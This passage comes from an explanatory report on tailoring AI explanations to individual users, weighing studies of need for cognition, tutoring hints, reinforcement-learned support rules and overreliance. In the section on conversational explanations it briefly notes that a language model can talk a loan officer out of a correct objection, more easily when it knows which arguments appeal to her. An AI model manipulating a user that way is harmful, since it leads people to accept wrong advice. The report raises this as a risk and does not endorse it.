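| The single case | Whether the user or the AI is more likely to be right about this applicant | A calibrated confidence score and an estimate of the user's own accuracy |

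The workflow by Ma and colleagues adapted to each question, having users answer first when they were more likely to be right. The same person could see advice immediately on one question and only after answering on the next.

### When sorting users pays

Suppose a share π of users are b points more accurate with design B than with design A, and the rest are a points more accurate with A. The system assigns each user to the right design with probability q.

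Compared with giving everyone A, the only users affected are those who get B. Some of them gain b and the others, whom the system sorted wrongly, lose a. The average change is

π·q·b − (1 − π)·(1 − q)·a,

so sorting beats giving everyone A only if

π·q·b > (1 − π)·(1 − q)·a.

If a fifth of users do better with explanation B and the rest do better with explanation A, a system that chooses between them can do more harm than giving everyone A. Assume that switching a user from A to B helps the first group as much as it hurts the second, and that the system sorts a share q of each group correctly. Adapting then helps overall only when 0.2q exceeds 0.8(1 − q), so q must exceed 0.8. A system that sorts three quarters of users correctly would do more harm than good, because it would correctly switch 15% of all users to B and wrongly switch 20%.

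Compared with giving everyone B, sorting helps the users who do better with A and get it, and harms those who do better with B but get A. The condition is

(1 − π)·q·a > π·(1 − q)·b.

With a = b, q must exceed π, which is only 0.2 in the example. But beating B is easy there, because B is a poor choice for most people. The system has to beat whichever single design is better, so with equal stakes it must be right more often than a rule that puts everyone in the larger group. The table assumes that a and b are both four points:

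| Share who do better with B | Sorting accuracy needed | Gain at 80% accuracy | Gain with perfect sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 30% | 70% | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 20% | 80% | 0 | 0.8 points |
| 10% | 90% | −0.4 points | 0.4 points |

The gains from adapting explanations are measured against the better single design. In the audit, giving everyone the score raised accuracy by 2 points on average, and sorting users perfectly would raise it by 2.5. The system would have to sort more than 83% of users correctly to do better than giving everyone the score. An experiment would need about 12,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the extra half point.

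A four-item questionnaire for need for cognition, with a reliability of 0.67, would put about 80% of people on the correct side of the median if scores follow a normal distribution. But q is the chance of identifying who does better with B, and need for cognition predicts that imperfectly. If the trait correlates at 0.3 with a person's advantage from B, the questionnaire scores correlate with that advantage at only 0.25 and sort about 58% of people correctly. The gain in the top row of the table would then be 0.3 points instead of 2.

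These calculations are somewhat pessimistic because they treat every sorting mistake as equally harmful. The people a questionnaire most often misplaces are near the borderline and probably do about as well with either design.

### Hints for students who skip the explanations

A tutoring program at the University of British Columbia teaches an algorithm for problems where each choice limits the others, such as making a timetable. It tracks how students use its tools and gives hints, for example to reset the problem less often. Students can open up to six pages explaining why they received a hint and how the program chose it.

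In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) tested explanations of a learning program's hints with 72 students. The program judged that 25 needed no hints. Of the rest, 30 could open explanations and 17 couldn't. Students with a higher need for cognition looked at the explanations for longer per hint (p = 0.008). On average, the explanations made little difference to learning. Students who opened them achieved 49% of the possible improvement between tests before and after the session, compared with 45% for students without explanations (p = 0.7).

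Explanations seemed to help students who were low in conscientiousness (how organised and diligent a person is) and to hinder the others. Conati and colleagues tested this interaction directly (p = 0.035), but conscientiousness was one of 11 characteristics they tried. If none of them mattered, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 43%. The analysis also left out six students who never opened an explanation, so it compares the more curious students in the group offered explanations with everyone in the other group.

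Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, used these results to design a version of the explanations for students low in both need for cognition and conscientiousness. The first explanation page opened with the hint. If a student tried to close the explanations within 27 seconds, a box appeared with a message about the value of reading them and an option to close them anyway. The threshold was the median time students with a high need for cognition had spent on the pages in the earlier study.

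All 39 participants had scored below the median on both traits. Three received no hints, and the others used either the original or the tailored version:

| | Original version (16 students) | Tailored version (20 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the first explanation page | 3 | 14 |
| Time looking at explanations, per hint | 6.6 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 20% | 70% |

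An eye tracker measured the looking times, and the last two rows leave out a few students with missing or extreme data. Students with the tailored version also rated their general understanding of why they received hints more highly (p = 0.04). Most of the effect seems to have come from the page that opened by itself, since seven of the ten students who saw the box closed the explanations anyway.

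The result for engagement is convincing, but the result for learning is too large to take at face value. It implies that a randomly chosen student with the tailored version would outperform one with the original about 98% of the time. If students received 2.6 hints each, as in the earlier study, those with the tailored version spent only about a minute longer on explanations in a session of up to two and a half hours. Among students with the original version, the two who spent the longest reading the later pages learned very little.

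Across both groups, students who looked at explanations for longer also learned more (a correlation of 0.5). But the groups differed in both looking time and learning, so this correlation would appear even if looking longer made no difference within either group.

The experiment also included no students with high scores on the two traits. If opening the page automatically helps everyone, the program could do so by default and would not need a questionnaire. The case for sorting students depends on how those left out would respond, and on an earlier sign, possibly due to chance, that explanations hinder conscientious students.

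Bahel and colleagues describe a simpler experiment by Hostetter and others, also with a tutoring program, in which one-sentence explanations were written for either students who wanted to learn or students who wanted to work efficiently. The tailored sentences improved learning.

### Choosing the type of support by reinforcement learning

Designers can have a program learn the rule from data instead of writing it themselves. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues did this in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for a task in which people chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. In offline reinforcement learning, a program uses recorded decisions to learn which action earns the most reward in each situation, instead of experimenting on people as they work.

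The researchers first recorded how 142 people did with four types of support: no help, an explanation without a recommendation, both together, or both at the click of a button. They described each situation by the person's need for cognition (high or low), the person's knowledge at the start, their record on the topic in question, the topic itself and whether the AI was right. This makes 64 possible situations. For each situation s and type of support k, the program keeps a value Q(s, k), which it updates after every recorded decision:

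new Q(s, k) = Q(s, k) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, k′) − Q(s, k)).

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, α sets the size of the adjustment, and γ sets how much future rewards count. To maximise accuracy, the researchers rewarded each correct answer and set γ to zero. The formula then moves Q towards the share of correct answers that people gave with that support in that situation, and the program picks the type of support with the highest share. To maximise learning, they rewarded a correct answer given without help on a later question and set γ to 0.99.

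The 142 people made 3,408 decisions in the supported part of the study, or about 13 for each combination of situation and support. The average was only about 7 in situations where the AI was wrong, so many of the program's choices must have been based on little data. The researchers were therefore right to test the learned rules on new people, 316 in one experiment and 964 in another.

In both experiments, people who used the rule for accuracy were more accurate than people who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. In the larger experiment, they were also more accurate than people who saw only explanations and people whose support was chosen at random. People with a low need for cognition reached 77% accuracy in that experiment, although the AI was right on only 73% of the questions.

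However, the program knew whether the AI was right. The rule mostly showed the recommendation when the AI was right and mostly withheld help when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A real system has only a confidence score, so it would withhold some good advice and show some bad advice. The experiments therefore estimate what adapting to each case could achieve if the system knew whether the AI was right.

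The two experiments provide less support for adapting explanations to need for cognition. The best rules for accuracy did not differ significantly between people with high and low need for cognition (p = 0.10). The best rules for learning did differ (p = 0.002), and gave low scorers more explanations without recommendations. In the smaller experiment, low scorers learned more with this rule than with the rule for accuracy (p = 0.02), but not significantly more than people who always saw a recommendation and explanation (p = 0.80). The larger experiment found no significant difference in learning between the rules. In both experiments, everyone who used a learned rule got the one for their own level of need for cognition. Neither experiment tested an otherwise identical rule that ignored the trait, so they can't show how much adapting to it helped.

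One clear difference in the records was how often people asked for help. When help was available at the click of a button, low scorers clicked 21% of the time and high scorers 52%. Many low scorers therefore get no help from a button, so they avoid the AI's mistakes but also miss its good advice.

How to adapt explanations also depends on the goal. In the larger experiment, low scorers who always saw explanations without recommendations learned more than those who also saw recommendations (p = 0.04), but they followed the AI's mistakes more often (p = 0.04). A bank might accept this when training recruits, but probably not when clearing a backlog of applications.

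### Adapting to how a person relies on the AI

Personality traits may be a poor guide for adapting explanations because they are only loosely related to how people use advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that a person's rate of overreliance stayed stable throughout a study but correlated only marginally with need for cognition and the other personality traits measured. The researchers could not reliably predict this rate beforehand, and they suggest that a system should learn it as the person works and adjust its support accordingly.

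Learning it takes time, because a system can observe overreliance only when the advice is wrong. Suppose half of the officers follow 70% of wrong advice and the other half follow 30%, and the AI is wrong on a quarter of cases. The system classes an officer as an overrelier if she followed more than half of the wrong advice she received:

| Cases handled | Wrong advice among them | Officers sorted correctly |
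|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 70% |
| 12 | 3 | 78% |
| 20 | 5 | 84% |
| 36 | 9 | 90% |

After 20 cases, this is more accurate than a short questionnaire. If the AI were wrong on only 5% of cases, reaching the same accuracy would take about 100 cases, and officers who differ less from each other would take longer to sort.

The system also needs data on which advice was wrong. A bank learns of a default only months or years later, and it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. It could mix in old cases with known outcomes, but loan officers may treat these differently if they recognise them.

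Updating can also lead the system to remove a design that is working. When the system makes a trusting officer give her own answer first, she will probably follow less wrong advice. If the system then classifies her as careful, it will remove that design and her overreliance will return. To avoid this, the system has to estimate her reliance separately for each design.

Trust can also change from one question to the next, and *Adjust for Trust* describes a system that responds to these changes. In its experiments, people make 30 decisions each, some with an AI that is right 71% of the time and has calibrated confidence scores, and some with an overconfident AI that is right 64% of the time. The overconfident AI is a useful test because responding to low trust with a supporting explanation can do harm when the distrust is justified.

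### Explanations written for one reader

The systems described so far choose from a few designs prepared in advance, but a language model can write a new explanation for each user. If the prompt describes Ana as an accountant who knows the local farms, the model can leave out the definition of a debt ratio and compare the applicant with other farms.

In a conversation, the system may not need to estimate a trait, because the user's questions reveal what she is missing. For example, an officer can ask whether the late payments fell in the month when the bank changed its payment system. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of conversational AI that adapts its style or its use of context, notes that such exchanges can improve appropriate reliance compared with static explanations. They can also increase overreliance when the AI is wrong. A model can talk an officer out of a correct objection,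 and more easily if it knows which arguments appeal to her.

Conversational explanations do not remove the differences between users either, because users have to ask questions. The low scorers who rarely clicked a button for help may ask few, and officers who are confident but wrong have no reason to ask any.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* also recommends measuring people's decisions separately from their opinion of the AI, because one can change without the other. To test tailoring by a language model, researchers could have the same model write each explanation for the actual user, for an average reader, or for a different user's profile. If people given explanations written for them did no better than the others, any gain would come from the model's clear writing, not its knowledge of the user. As in any test of reliance, some of the advice would have to be wrong.

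### Are users too alike to sort?

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) ask whether personalising explanations is a "rabbit hole". They had 149 people spend 20 minutes reviewing online comments that an AI had labelled toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, LIME highlighted the ten most important words, and a chart showed their weights. Participants could correct the AI's label, add words and change the weights.

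Nimmo and colleagues measured people's age, gender, experience with AI and five broad personality traits. They compared these with people's engagement with the system, trust in it, perceived understanding of it, and performance on 12 questions about how it worked. Only age and openness (curiosity and interest in new ideas) were related to actual understanding in a model that fitted the data. Older and more open people understood less. Ten more years of age went with a score about half a point lower, out of 15. Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more similar than different, and that designers should look first at larger groups, such as data scientists, domain experts and regulators.

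The study had enough people to detect large differences but not small ones. The researchers calculated that they needed at least 117 participants to detect an effect size of 0.2, and that their final sample could detect 0.15. If these are values of Cohen's f², the usual measure for this kind of analysis, 0.15 means that the characteristics together explain about 13% of the variation in the outcome. With 149 people, a single characteristic with a true correlation of 0.1 would reach significance less than one time in four. The effect of experience with AI was also hard to test, because nearly everyone rated theirs between 1 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The openness result could be a false positive, since the analysis covered eight characteristics and four outcomes. The researchers also doubt that their ten-item questionnaire measures openness well.

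A larger sample would not solve the main problem, which is that everyone saw the same type of explanation. The study compares people, while personalisation depends on whether different people need different designs. In this invented example, a trait has no effect at all on understanding with highlighted words:

| | Understanding with highlighted words | Understanding with similar past cases |
|---|---|---|
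| High on the trait | 60% | 70% |
| Low on the trait | 60% | 50% |

Researchers who tested only highlighted words would find no difference and might conclude that the trait doesn't matter, although choosing the right design for each person would raise average understanding from 60% to 65%. A trait can also predict scores without helping the system choose a design. Older people scored lower in the study of flagged comments, but they might score lower with every design. If that study had split its 149 participants between two designs, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if the interaction was larger than about 0.9 standard deviations.

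Their practical objections are stronger. Filling in a questionnaire is worthwhile only for people who will use a system repeatedly, and lay users use few systems with explanations that way. Even where a user characteristic matters, nobody yet knows which design would work better for, say, older users. The sorting condition assumes that designs A and B already exist, but finding a B that is better for a known group is the harder part.

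Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, gave each of 698 people one of six written scenarios, such as a refused loan, a high risk of heart disease or a film recommendation. Each person ranked six explanations of the AI's decision. One listed all the causes, others were selective and mentioned only a few, and several were contrastive, meaning that they compared the outcome with a different one.

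The full list of causes was the most popular explanation overall, but preferences varied by scenario. For the refused loan, people preferred the counterfactual and the comparison with a successful applicant. For a late arrival, they valued a comparison with their own earlier journeys about as highly as the full list. People also differed within scenarios. In written comments, 17 people liked being compared with similar people and 14 disliked it. More educated people found the full list easier to understand, though most statistical links between personal characteristics and ratings were weak.

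These results show that users differ in which explanations they prefer. But participants imagined being the person affected by the decision and had no advice to accept or reject, so the study can't show that anyone would make better decisions with the explanation they preferred.

### Liking, privacy and stereotypes

Users' ratings of explanations are easy to collect, but adapting to them could reinforce users' mistakes. Ahn and Alikhani found that 135 people justified their rankings by naming factors they already considered important or irrelevant, such as income in the loan scenario. A system that learned from such ratings would show each user the reasons she already believes, so it would confirm a loan officer's mistake about an applicant.

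People may also prefer explanations that help them less. In the meal experiment, people with a high need for cognition wanted to use the plain explanations more than the designs that made them think. Students tended to rate the tailored tutoring explanations as more distracting and confusing than the original ones, although they learned more with them. Conati and colleagues describe work by Tintarev and Masthoff in which explanations limited to the features a user cared about increased satisfaction with the explanations but not with the recommended items. Under the sorting condition, ratings are useful only if they identify the better design often enough. If people tend to prefer the design that misleads them, q falls below one half, and a system that follows their ratings does worse than one that assigns designs at random.

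Estimating people's characteristics also requires data about them. Both tutoring studies suggest that a system could detect traits from a person's clicks or eye movements instead of a questionnaire. This saves the user time, but she may not know it is happening. At work, a manager might judge an employee by a record of how often she follows wrong advice. If she expects this, she may reject some advice just to look independent, which makes the estimate less accurate. Some participants in the study by Ahn and Alikhani objected to explanations that mentioned demographic details such as gender or marital status, and one wrote that the data collected "makes me distrust the system".

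A system can guess users' traits from age, gender or education instead of measuring them, but the guesses are often wrong. In the study of flagged comments, age and actual understanding had a correlation of −0.24. If a designer gave a simplified explanation to everyone above the median age, about 42% of them would understand the system better than the typical participant, assuming normally distributed scores. These users would lose information because other people their age tend to score lower.

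Such mistakes can also be self-perpetuating. If the system classifies an officer as bad with numbers and hides the confidence scores, it collects no evidence that she can use them well. Occasionally showing her the other design would reveal the mistake, but it would also sometimes give people the worse design. Ahn and Alikhani recommend explaining to users how the system arrived at its estimate and letting them correct it. This works well for preferences and for facts such as training, but less well for overreliance, because an officer who follows too much wrong advice usually doesn't know that the advice was wrong.
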